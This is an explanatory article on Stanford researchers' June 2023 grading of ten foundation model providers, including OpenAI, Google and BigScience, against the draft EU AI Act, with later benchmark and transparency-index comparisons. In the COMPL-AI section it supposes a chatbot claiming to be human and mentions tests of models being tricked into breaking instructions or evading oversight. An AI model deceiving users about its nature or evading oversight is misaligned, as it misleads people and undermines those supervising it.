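# Stanford's June 2023 grading of foundation model providers against the draft EU AI Act

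## The draft law and the researchers who graded against it

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. On 15 June 2023, while it was still a draft, four researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published grades for ten developers of large AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) checked what each developer had made public against twelve requirements from the version the European Parliament had adopted the day before. They found that the developers largely did not comply. Most disclosed little about the copyrighted material in their training data, the energy used in training, their efforts to reduce risks, or their testing.

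### Foundation models and the AI Act

A foundation model learns from a broad mass of data, and people can then adapt it to many tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4 and BLOOM, which came from the company Hugging Face and the BigScience research project. Developers used to build a separate model for each application. A foundation model costs far more to make, but the expense makes sense because so many products can run on the same model. The most capable ones cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a submission that Stanford CRFM (2023) and Princeton researchers sent to the US Commerce Department three days before the grades appeared.

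The provider is the organisation that develops the model and makes it available. An organisation that builds an AI system on top of that model is a downstream provider. One example in the submission is Khan Academy, an education non-profit whose AI tutor, Khanmigo, runs on GPT-4. Khan Academy is responsible to its pupils for what Khanmigo tells them, but it has no say in how OpenAI trains GPT-4.

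The AI Act originally had few provisions for foundation models. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use, so a system that helps officials examine asylum applications, for example, would carry heavy duties. But a foundation model has no single use when its developer trains it. According to the Macau Daily Times' *In global rush to regulate AI, Europe set to be trailblazer*, lawmakers had considered including general-purpose systems but were unsure how to do so, or even whether they needed to.

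OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Coulter and Mukherjee's April 2023 Reuters article, *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, describes what followed, based on interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. The Commission's 108-page proposal contained the word "chatbot" once. As late as February 2023, Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members steering the bill through Parliament, said it would not cover generative AI in any depth. On 17 April, he and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, proposed that companies with generative systems disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. A small group of members settled the new rules within 11 days.

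The group had stricter options. The conservative member Axel Voss wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission before using their work, but his colleagues rejected that as too restrictive. Others inside and outside Parliament had called for banning ChatGPT or classifying it as high-risk. Disclosure was the moderate choice, which may explain why the members agreed on it so quickly.

National governments were already debating general-purpose systems before ChatGPT came out, as MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* pointed out. A text from France, which then chaired the Council (the body where those governments sit), was under discussion on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. But the Council's common position of December 2022 left some requirements for these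 systems to implementing acts, which are secondary rules that follow once a law is in place, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023) explains. In Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023), Tudorache recalled that the Council had thought it too early to regulate such models, and said that "the reality has changed". ChatGPT's success persuaded Parliament to write duties for the models' developers into the Act itself.

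### The vote of 14 June 2023

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The directly elected Parliament and the Council then each settle on their own version. Negotiators from the three institutions reconcile the versions in closed talks, known as the trilogue, and the result becomes law only if both Parliament and the Council approve it.

Two parliamentary committees backed the foundation model rules in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the procedure file for the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The bill then went back to the committees for negotiation with the other institutions. The large majority strengthened the position of Parliament's negotiators, but the vote created no duties for anyone. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), an American law firm, counted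 three versions of the Act at that point: the Commission's, the Council's and Parliament's.

A provider that ignored all of Parliament's version on 15 June 2023 therefore broke no law. "Compliance" in the Stanford grades means conformity with rules that might later become binding. Bommasani and colleagues attached the condition "if enacted, obeyed, and enforced" to their predictions, and wrote that their reading of the draft was not genuine statutory interpretation. The June text never came into force. The position that the European Parliament (2024) adopted the following March replaced the June amendments. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the final Act took effect on 1 August 2024, and its provisions on general-purpose AI models took effect a year later.

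### The duties in Article 28b and Annex VIII

The draft defined a foundation model as a model trained "on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The text adopted by the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), set out most of the duties of foundation model providers in a new Article 28b. Providers had to meet these duties before putting a model on the market, whether they sold it alone, built it into a product, ran it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. The draft exempted most other open-source AI components, but not foundation models. It did not class foundation models as high-risk. For a breach, a company faced a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

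Some of the duties involved disclosure. Article 28b required providers to register each model in a public EU database, and Section C of Annex VIII listed what the entry had to contain. The other disclosures went to narrower audiences or applied only to generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video.

| What the provider had to disclose | To whom | Where in the draft |
|---|---|---|
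| Data sources | The public, through the EU database | Annex VIII, Section C |
| Capabilities, limitations and foreseeable risks; the measures against those risks; any risks left unmitigated, and why | The public, through the EU database | Annex VIII, Section C |
| Training resources, including computing power and training time | The public, through the EU database | Annex VIII, Section C |
| Performance, including on public or industry benchmarks; results of internal and external testing | The public, through the EU database | Annex VIII, Section C |
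| The EU countries where the model is available | The public, through the EU database | Annex VIII, Section C |
| Technical documentation and instructions for use | Downstream providers; national authorities on request, for ten years | Article 28b(2)(e) and (3) |
| A "sufficiently detailed summary" of the use of copyrighted training data (generative models only) | The public | Article 28b(4)(c) |
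| The fact that a person is dealing with an AI system (generative models only) | Users | Article 28b(4)(a) |

The entry on copyright covers only disclosure. A provider could publish an exemplary summary and still be infringing copyright, because the draft left the existing law on infringement unchanged. The summary would only have made it easier for an author or a photographer to find out whether they had grounds to sue. Parliament also didn't say how much detail was sufficient, so a lenient regulator might have accepted a list of websites, while a strict one might have wanted the titles of books.

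The rest were duties to act, and they took up more of Article 28b than disclosure did. Of the seven points in its main list, five concern how a provider builds and manages a model:

- It had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts for instance, and to document the risks that it could not remove.
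- It could use only datasets under proper data governance, which meant examining whether the sources were suitable and whether they were biased.
- It had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability (how far people can understand the model's workings), corrigibility (how far they can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and to keep to them for as long as the model was in use.
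- It had to apply technical standards for saving energy and resources, and to build models in such a way that someone could measure and log their consumption.
- It had to set up a quality management system to ensure and document that it met the other duties.

The draft also required providers of generative models to train, and where applicable design, their models with adequate safeguards against output that breaches EU law, without harming freedom of expression.

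The duties to disclose and the duties to act overlap somewhat. On risk, for instance, a provider must reduce the risks under Article 28b and describe them under Annex VIII. The distinction still matters a good deal when grading a company from outside, because an outsider can check in an afternoon whether a provider has published the computing power behind a model, but not whether its quality management system works.

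The wording made the duties to act even harder to check. The word "appropriate" occurs six times in the first three points of the list, and the draft left its meaning to technical standards and official guidance, neither of which existed yet. The duty to apply energy-saving standards would begin only once those standards had been published. Parliament acknowledged in the draft's preamble that expertise in assessing foundation models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed. No one in June 2023 could say with authority whether GPT-4 was appropriately interpretable. Bommasani and colleagues counted 22 requirements on foundation model providers in the draft and graded providers on the twelve they thought they could judge from public information.

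The draft also contains small errors that suggest the members worked quickly. The heading of Section C cites point (e) of Article 28b as the source of the duty to register, but point (e) covers technical documentation and registration is in point (g). Negotiators would normally catch such errors in the trilogue, but in June 2023 the researchers had to work with the text as it stood.

### The graders and their aims

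Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Daniel Zhang and Percy Liang did the grading at CRFM, which is part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Bommasani and Liang had helped coin the term "foundation model", which Parliament was using in its draft by 2023. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the 2021 Stanford report that introduced the term, lists Bommasani first and Liang last among its authors. Zhang, who managed policy initiatives at the institute, said in Tech Brew's *Stanford: Most large AI systems don't meet proposed EU requirements* that the group was drawn to Parliament's version because no other version so far had separate requirements for foundation model providers.

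The researchers wanted to establish how providers currently behaved, and so how much the Act would change their practices if it passed. They also wanted to advise EU lawmakers on where to tighten the draft, governments elsewhere on what to take from it, and providers on how to improve.

The advice rested on the view that transparency should come first in AI policy. Bommasani and colleagues treat it as a precondition for the rest, because scientists cannot study a model, and regulators cannot supervise it, without basic facts about what went into it and how people use it. The submission to the Commerce Department makes the same point more bluntly: "we cannot govern what we cannot see". As evidence, the researchers cite social media, arguing that governments failed to make platforms be transparent and that this failure led to many of the platforms' harms.

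This argument is persuasive about what should come first, but less persuasive about what is sufficient. Under the draft, a provider could truthfully report in the EU database that it had done nothing about a given risk, explain why, and meet the annex's literal requirements. Only the duty to act in Article 28b would then require it to address the risk.

The researchers worried that providers were becoming more secretive just as their models were reaching a mass public. Their main example was OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. The researchers noted that Google was similarly open about leaving much of the detail on data and compute out of its PaLM 2 report. Parliament now proposed to make some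 of the information OpenAI had withheld compulsory, since Annex VIII lists both data sources and training compute.

Bommasani and colleagues replied that disclosure should be commercially feasible if the providers moved together, whether under an industry standard or a law. The reasoning seems sound, since a company that reveals how it trains its models gets its rivals' information in return if they must do the same. But this answers only the competitive half of OpenAI's explanation. If details of a model's construction would help someone build a dangerous one, requiring every provider to publish them does not remove the danger. The weight of that objection depends on how much detail a regulator would demand, and a description of data sources reveals far less than full training instructions.

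The graders openly favored the Act. They predicted that enacting and enforcing it would bring "significant positive change", and they wanted Parliament's text to go further in places. They asked for rules requiring providers to disclose how people actually use their models, such as for medical advice or drafting legal documents, and suggested applying those rules only to the most influential providers to spare smaller firms. They also wanted the EU to specify which aspects of performance providers had to report, naming accuracy, robustness, fairness and efficiency, and to give its enforcement agencies the technical staff to check those reports.

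## How the grades were produced, and what they could measure

### From 22 requirements to twelve

The duties of foundation model providers were spread across Parliament's 349-page text. Bommasani and colleagues first searched it for "foundation model" and related terms, which led them mostly to Article 28b and Annex VIII. They then followed the cross-references from those passages, because some general provisions also applied to foundation models. Finally, they read the whole document to catch anything they had missed. They found 22 requirements and dropped ten of them.

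Five of the ten omitted requirements made little sense before the Act applied: registering the model in the EU database, complying with Article 28b before going to market, running a quality management system, guarding against illegal output, and reaching "appropriate levels" of performance, safety and the like. Two others, naming the provider and naming the model, were trivial because everyone knew the names. The duty to keep documentation for ten years was premature for such a young technology. A set of general principles added nothing, because the draft treated providers that met the more specific duties as meeting the principles too. The last, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, overlapped with the duty to disclose machine-generated content.

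The cuts, though each is easy to defend, removed several of the duties to act. The graders acknowledge in a footnote that they left out a few of the most substantive requirements because outsiders could not assess them without more transparency and established standards. They conclude that their scores underestimate how hard it would be to comply with all 22. The omission could also have changed the ranking, since a company with a strong security team and a thin technical report might do better on the missing duties than on the twelve that remained.

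### The scoring scales

Parliament had not specified how thorough a provider's descriptions needed to be, so the researchers used their expertise to write a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement. The table shows what the *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* required for full marks.

| Group | Requirement | What earned 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data sources | One point each for a general description, the stages of training, the sizes of the sources, and specific origins such as Wikipedia or Reddit |
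| Data | Data governance | An explicit rule that data must pass governance measures before the provider uses it |
| Data | Copyrighted data | A detailed separation of copyrighted from other material |
| Compute | Compute | One point each for model size; training time with the number and type of chips; training FLOPs; and context, such as who supplied the computing power or how the provider counted FLOPs |
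| Compute | Energy | One point each for energy use, emissions, the method of measurement, and steps to reduce either |
| Model | Capabilities and limitations | A detailed discussion based on evaluations or specific examples |
| Model | Risks and mitigations | One point each for a list of risks, a list of mitigations, how well they work, and why the remaining risks cannot be mitigated |
| Model | Evaluations | One point each for accuracy on several benchmarks, unintentional harms such as bias, intentional harms such as malicious use, and other factors such as robustness |
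| Model | Testing | Up to two points for internal testing, one for outside evaluation and one for outside attempts to make the model fail |
| Deployment | Machine-generated content | Up to three points for disclosure within the provider's own services, and one for a mechanism that works beyond them, such as a watermark |
| Deployment | Member states | An account of the provider's practice in each EU country |
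| Deployment | Downstream documentation | A clear way of getting documentation to downstream providers |

Some of the scales are additive. On compute, energy, risks and evaluations, for example, a provider collects a point for each item it publishes, and it doesn't matter which items come first. Other scales, such as those for copyright and data governance, consist of levels, and the grader decides which level fits best. The copyright scale runs as follows:

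- 0 points: no description.
- 1 point: a vague acknowledgement, for instance that the model learned from "Internet data".
- 2 or 3 points: some grounded discussion of specific copyrighted materials.
- 4 points: a detailed separation of copyrighted from non-copyrighted data.

The additive scales leave less room for judgement, since two people will seldom disagree about whether a company has published its model's size. The copyright scale gives 2 points and 3 points the same description, so two people could easily give the same paragraph on copyrighted books different scores.

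Suppose that an invented provider, Larkspur AI, announces that it trained a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a common measure of size) for 40 days on 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips. It publishes nothing about FLOPs, energy or emissions, and doesn't say whose data centre it used. Larkspur would score 2 out of 4 on compute, with one point for model size and one for hardware and training time, and 0 on energy.

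Yet anyone could roughly estimate Larkspur's energy use. If each chip draws 400 watts, 1,000 chips running for 960 hours use 384,000 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. On the energy scale as written, a company earns points for stating such a figure but not for publishing the facts others would need to calculate it.

### Two graders and a panel

The researchers picked one flagship model for each of the ten providers, which gave them 120 scores to assign. The two lead authors scored everything separately, using only public information. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the matches two graders would get by luck:

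κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of scores on which the graders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader used each score. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed on every score.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. Later in 2023, the same four researchers and several colleagues graded ten companies on 100 yes-or-no questions for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Their two graders agreed 85.2% of the time, but with only two possible answers they would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance, so the corrected figure, kappa, was 0.67.

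Bommasani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.74 for the June grades. By a common convention, any value from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. They don't give the raw rate of agreement. If both graders had used all five scores equally often, they would have matched on 20% of the scores by chance, and a kappa of 0.74 would mean that they matched on about 79%, or 95 of the 120.

That level of agreement is respectable for scales that leave so much room for judgement. But the graders had helped to write the scales, and people who hadn't might agree less. The standard form of kappa also treats a disagreement between 0 and 4 the same as one between 2 and 3. Even perfect agreement would not show that the scales measured the right thing.

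All four authors then met as a panel and settled the final scores. They published a justification and sources for every grade so that providers and readers could check it. The panel may not always have kept to the written scales. Greenberg reports in *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?* that Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, received 1 point for member states, though that scale allows only 0, 2 or 4.

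The published justifications also matter because Bommasani, the first of the lead authors, had connections to BLOOM, which came first in the June grading. He had co-written a paper that guided BLOOM's data governance, and he was one of more than 350 authors of the paper on BLOOM itself. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* discloses these connections, but the June post does not mention them. Nothing suggests that they affected the scores, and BLOOM's developers published a great deal. Still, an outside grader would have been a useful check, particularly on data governance, where the scale relies on judgement.

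The June post invited providers to respond to their scores. For the October index, the researchers sent companies their scores before publication and gave them two weeks to object. Eight of the ten did, contesting an average of 8.75 scores each and gaining an average of 1.25 points out of 100. If the June grades contained factual errors at a similar rate, correcting them would have changed little. The researchers also switched to yes-or-no scoring for the index, partly to reduce subjectivity, but acknowledged that it loses information. A company that discloses too little to meet the threshold gets the same zero as one that discloses nothing.

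### Whether the scores measured compliance

The grades measured what companies were publishing, not what they could do under a binding law. In June 2023 no provider had a legal reason to prepare an entry for a database that didn't exist. Two companies could also score 0 on different requirements and need very different amounts of time to comply. One that scored 0 on compute might have the exact figure in its files and be able to comply in an afternoon, while one that scored 0 on copyright might never have catalogued its training data and might need months.

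Bommasani and colleagues partly answer this. They set out to describe companies' current conduct, which they expected to change once the companies faced fines. They also argued that compliance was feasible, because taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives 42 points out of 48. So the grades are best read as a measure of how much more companies would have to publish, and only a weak measure of how difficult that would be.

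Bommasani and colleagues had also disclaimed any legal interpretation, and they warned that the requirements, the models and the accepted reading of the law would probably change before the Act took effect. Zhang told Tech Brew that the draft did not go into specifics about enforcement or evaluation metrics. These caveats are a fair reply to anyone who took the scores for a legal verdict, but the paper's title makes that mistake more likely by asking whether providers "comply".

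A harder problem is that some of the scales don't match the duties. The energy scale is the clearest case. The draft required providers to save energy and to build models that allowed their energy use to be logged, but the researchers scored whether providers had published figures. A company with excellent logging tools that published nothing would score 0, while one with no logging tools that published a rough estimate would earn points. The duty to save energy also depended on technical standards that didn't exist yet. Six months later, the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on what Article 28b would cost providers, noted that the article still had none. The energy scores are therefore useful as a measure of how openly companies reported their consumption, but they don't measure compliance with the draft's duties.

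The scale for member states, by contrast, was stricter than Parliament's draft, which required providers only to list the countries where the model was available. A provider that listed them accurately would have met that requirement but earned only 2 points out of 4, because the top score required a discussion of its practice in each country. None of the scales marks the score at which a provider complies, so even 48 out of 48 would not have a clear legal meaning.

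As with the draft's own database entries, disclosure can substitute for action. A provider that listed its risks and explained why it had not mitigated them would earn 2 points. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* makes the same logic explicit, giving the point for wages to a company that admits to paying data workers one cent an hour but not to one that pays $20 an hour and keeps it private. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) later sorted the final Act's requirements into disclosures and substantive duties, but the June total combines both kinds.

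Another weakness of the total is that every requirement carries the same weight. A provider could gain 4 points for describing its practice in each EU country, the same number as for disclosing its risks, its mitigations, how well they work and why some risks remain. Few people would think these equally important. The Stanford researchers give no reason for the equal weights. One possible defence is that the law does not rank its requirements, which is how COMPL-AI, a later project that tests models against the final Act, justifies its own simple averages. That explains why a grader might hesitate to choose weights, but adding up the scores amounts to choosing equal ones. The scores for individual requirements are more informative than the total.

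*Counter Turing Test CT^2* (2023), which proposes an automatic measure of how easily people can detect AI-generated text, objects that people assigned the Stanford scores by hand and must redo them whenever the models change. This is true, and a note on the Stanford post now limits the results to June 2023. But the proposed replacement would not help much with most of the twelve requirements. For example, how easily a detector spots a model's text doesn't show whether the company has disclosed its data sources.

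### Testing the models instead of reading the documents

In October 2024, ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, which ran benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) on the models themselves. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) described the Stanford work as a high-level qualitative assessment that lacked technical requirements and benchmarks. COMPL-AI also used the final Act, including its rules for high-risk systems, so its scores are not comparable with the June 2023 grades.

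COMPL-AI translated the Act into eighteen technical requirements and connected twelve of them to public benchmarks, according to *VERA* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing such results. It tested twelve language models, nine open and three closed, on up to 23 benchmarks and converted each result to a score between 0 and 1. COMPL-AI has no official status, although a European Commission spokesperson quoted by INSAIT (2024) welcomed it as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements.

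To grade disclosure of machine-generated content, the Stanford researchers looked for what the provider had done to inform people. Guldimann and colleagues instead asked each model 74 yes-or-no questions, some of them intentionally misleading, and counted how often it denied being human. Only the second method would reveal a chatbot that claims to be a person despite its provider's admirable disclosure policy.

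Benchmarks can also test some of the duties that the Stanford researchers had to drop. For example, COMPL-AI tests whether a model's answers stay consistent when a question contains spelling errors, and whether a user can trick the model into breaking its instructions. Scores for robustness and safety ranged from 0.40 for Mistral-7B Instruct to 0.83 for GPT-4 Turbo. No one could have learned these scores from the companies' published policies. However, Guldimann and colleagues could not test corrigibility either, because it had no clear technical definition and no benchmark.

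Their method was weakest on training data, where the Stanford grading was most informative. They could not assess whether the data was suitable, because they had no access to it. Their copyright test checked whether models had memorised passages from a sample of copyrighted books, and nearly every model got an almost perfect score. The researchers considered the copyright and privacy benchmarks largely ineffective. A model that doesn't reproduce passages from a book may still have been trained on it, and only the provider can say whether it was.

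Measuring energy use also depends on what the provider discloses. COMPL-AI has a form that calculates energy consumption and carbon footprint from the type and number of a provider's chips, their power draw and the training time. Larkspur, the invented company that scored 0 on the Stanford scale, would need to add only the power draw to get an estimate. No benchmark can extract these facts from a finished model. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that no popular model met even the Act's non-technical requirements, mainly because developers disclosed too little about training and data. They cited the Stanford work as having noticed the same thing.

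Popular benchmarks also leave large gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the most powerful models to consider. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. Six benchmarks are a small sample, and specialised safety tests exist, but a high average score on popular benchmarks provides almost no information about these dangers.

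Neither method can check how a company runs itself. A regulator would need the company's internal records to do that. Those records could also help a provider, since Guldimann and colleagues note that some companies might be able to show regulators better compliance than outsiders can see.

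## What the ten providers scored, and how disclosure has changed since

BLOOM scored 36 of the 48 available points, and no other model reached 30. Luminous came last with 5. The totals below come from the researchers' chart, reprinted in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), except for GPT-NeoX's, which comes from The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act*. People can download an open model's weights (the numbers set during training), while a closed model is available only through its provider's service.

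| Provider | Model | Release | Total out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and BigScience | BLOOM | Open | 36 |
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX | Open | 29 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Closed | 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Closed | 25 |
| Cohere | Command | Closed | 23 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion v2 | Open | 22 |
| Meta | LLaMA | Open | 21 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Closed | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude | Closed | 7 |
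| Aleph Alpha | Luminous | Closed | 5 |

The average is 20.3 points, or 42% of the maximum. Seven models scored between 21 and 36, and the other three scored 8 or less. Differences of a point or two, such as those among Command, Stable Diffusion v2 and LLaMA, depend on a few judgement calls and mean little, but the 13-point gap between LLaMA and Jurassic-2 is too wide to explain that way. For OpenAI, the researchers graded the model GPT-4, though some news reports, including Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), attributed the result to the chatbot ChatGPT.

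Techzine's *Research* breaks down the score for Luminous:

- **1 point each:** compute, capabilities and limitations, evaluations, machine-generated content, and member states.
- **0 points each:** data sources, data governance, copyrighted data, energy, risks and mitigations, testing, and downstream documentation.

Aleph Alpha got one point on compute for publishing one of four items, such as the model's size, and one point on capabilities for a vague description. The written scale did not allow the score of 1 that Luminous got for member states, but it would still have come last with a 0 or a 2.

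Techzine noted that Luminous, despite its low score, already had a contract with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which was to offer it through a language model service. Hewlett Packard Enterprise may have seen private documentation, but the graders could count only public information.

### The four weak areas

Bommasani and colleagues identified four areas in which many providers scored only 0 or 1: copyrighted data, compute and energy, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing.

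Providers scored worst on copyright. Few disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data, although many had taken data from the Internet, where much of the material is probably under copyright. It was also unclear whether developers could legally train on such material, or whether their models could reproduce it. This gave providers a reason not to disclose, since a list of copyrighted works would help anyone planning to sue. Providers did better on data sources in general, but DailyAI's *Stanford study tests foundational AI model compliance against the EU AI Act* (2023) counted four that fell short there too, and OpenAI earned only 1 point.

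Providers reported energy use and emissions inconsistently, and experts disagreed about how to measure the energy used in training. That disagreement might excuse imprecise figures, but it hardly justifies leaving them out, because researchers had been publishing tools for such estimates since 2019. Techzine lists computing power, energy and copyright as the main gaps for both GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

Many providers listed the risks of their models, but relatively few described what they had done about them or how well it worked. As a result, Kevin Klyman told reporters, "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are". The draft would have required providers to explain why they could not mitigate the remaining risks, and none of the ten did. That explanation was worth one of the four points for risks, so no provider could have scored more than 3.

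The requirement was awkward to meet because it assumed that providers could not remove the risks they left in place. Sometimes they could, but doing so would cost too much or make the model less useful, and few companies would volunteer that.

Providers scored low on evaluation partly because the field was immature, whereas they mostly chose not to disclose compute. They rarely measured how easily people could misuse their models, how robust the models were to changes in the input, or how well they were calibrated, meaning whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. A company can publish the size of its model whenever it chooses, but it has to run these tests before it can publish results. Standards for the tests were also unfinished, especially for models that produce something other than text. The researchers pointed to one possible remedy in the United States, where Congress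 had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create facilities for testing AI.

### Open and closed releases

Open and closed models tended to lose points on different requirements. EleutherAI, a research group that gives its models away, earned 19 of the 20 points for data and compute but only 10 of the other 28. Google's PaLM 2 earned 11 of the 12 points for deployment, which covered machine-generated content, member states and downstream documentation, but only 16 of the other 36.

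Greenberg reports that only GPT-4, Claude and Luminous earned any points on the member-state requirement, which conflicts with these figures. Without points there, PaLM 2 could have scored at most 8 for deployment, but it scored 11, so it must have earned at least 3 for member states. The researchers' own figure is more reliable than Greenberg's account.

Bommasani and colleagues offer two reasons for the split. Organisations that release open models often value transparency, so they tend to publish how they built them. Closed models usually power a company's main products, so the company may treat the make-up of its training data as a competitive advantage and any copyrighted material in it as a liability. The difference on deployment has more to do with control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how customers use it and set conditions, but once people have downloaded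 a model, its developer can do little to monitor or influence its use.

Some of these obstacles are harder to remove than others. Google could have published PaLM 2's data sources at any time, but EleutherAI had no practical way to find out everywhere GPT-NeoX was running. The researchers therefore suggested that the EU strengthen the deployment requirements for whoever brings a model to market, so that someone in the supply chain would be accountable.

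The four open models averaged 27 points and the six closed ones just under 16. Release strategy explains only part of the difference, since the closed models ranged from 5 to 27 and three of them outscored both LLaMA and Stable Diffusion v2. Aleph Alpha's Luminous, a proprietary model, scored 0 on both testing and risks, so DailyAI went too far when it described proprietary models as heavily tested, with robust measures against risk. The researchers advised companies like Aleph Alpha to copy the highest-scoring provider with a similar release strategy.

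According to The Decoder, open models in 2023 were improving but still performed worse than commercial ones. A company therefore could not get the best documentation and the best performance in one product.

### Whether one provider could earn nearly every point

Bommasani and colleagues based their claim that compliance was feasible on the combined score of OpenAI's GPT-4 and BigScience's BLOOM, which is 42 out of 48 when the higher of their two scores is counted on each requirement. Matching the other model wherever it did better would add 6 points to BLOOM's total and 17 to GPT-4's.

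At least one of the two organisations had already earned each of the 42 points in the combined score, so each point was achievable. But the combined score does not show that one organisation could earn them all. Suppose an invented provider, Larkspur AI, scores 4 on data sources and 0 on downstream documentation, while a rival scores 0 and 4. Their combined score is a perfect 8, though each has only 4. Whether Larkspur could reach 8 alone depends on whether publishing its data would make it harder to run the kind of business that produces good documentation for customers.

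The researchers' explanation of the split between open and closed developers suggests some conflict of this kind. To earn the additional points that BLOOM received, OpenAI would have had to publish facts it regarded as valuable to competitors. An open developer trying to match a closed one on deployment would have to keep track of copies it had already given away. But a company can run a model on its own servers and also publish what went into it. Google and OpenAI were unwilling to publish that information, though a fine could change that.

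The same post makes a more modest claim that is easier to accept, that many providers could reach the high 30s or 40s through "meaningful, but plausible, changes". Bommasani and colleagues saw no significant barrier to describing risks and limitations better or to reporting results on standard benchmarks, and considered the work minimal compared with building the model. They wrote that even open developers could do much more to identify machine-generated content and document their models for downstream providers.

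Later evidence supports the Stanford group's position. In December 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the group's Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM published some information that no other company did. A company can therefore disclose nearly everything that outside researchers ask for. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, so its example is weaker evidence of what a company with a mass-market chatbot would give up by doing the same.

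### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grew out of the June 2023 work and is broader. Its 100 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions.

| Edition | Companies | Average out of 100 | Top score | Source of the information |
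|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information that the researchers collected |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies, some of it new |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers collected information on six |

According to the list in Fortune (2023), the first edition covered eight of the ten providers from June and replaced Aleph Alpha and EleutherAI with Amazon and Inflection. For each of 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one company met the standard, but no company met more than 54. As in the 42-point argument, companies had shown that most kinds of disclosure were possible, but none had combined them. Training data, computing costs, and risks and mitigations were again among the weakest topics.

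For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed for the first time how many floating-point operations (FLOPs, the arithmetic steps of training) their models required and what hardware they used. New disclosures accounted for roughly half of Aleph Alpha's points. Some of the secrecy in 2023 evidently arose because nobody had asked in the right way, or because companies hadn't bothered to write things down.

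By December 2025 the average had fallen to 40.69, and the researchers found companies most opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models and the effects of that use. Companies tended to score poorly on disclosing both how they had acquired their data and its basic properties, such as size and composition. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic 0 for disclosure of the five largest public datasets used to build its model.

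The index's compute indicators include energy use, carbon emissions, water, hardware and the amount of computation. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOPs and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure, though its overall score of 66 was among the three highest. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, which includes model size. In June 2023, publishing model size alone earned a provider a point on compute.

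Evaluation looks better than it did then, as companies now tend to test their flagship models extensively and publish results on both capabilities and risks. But Wan and colleagues found that companies often explained too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects a model's ability or earlier training on the test material.

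### How far the scores can be compared

The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in disclosure. The researchers had rewritten the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. They also added four companies that scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before, and companies that prepare their own reports usually score higher.

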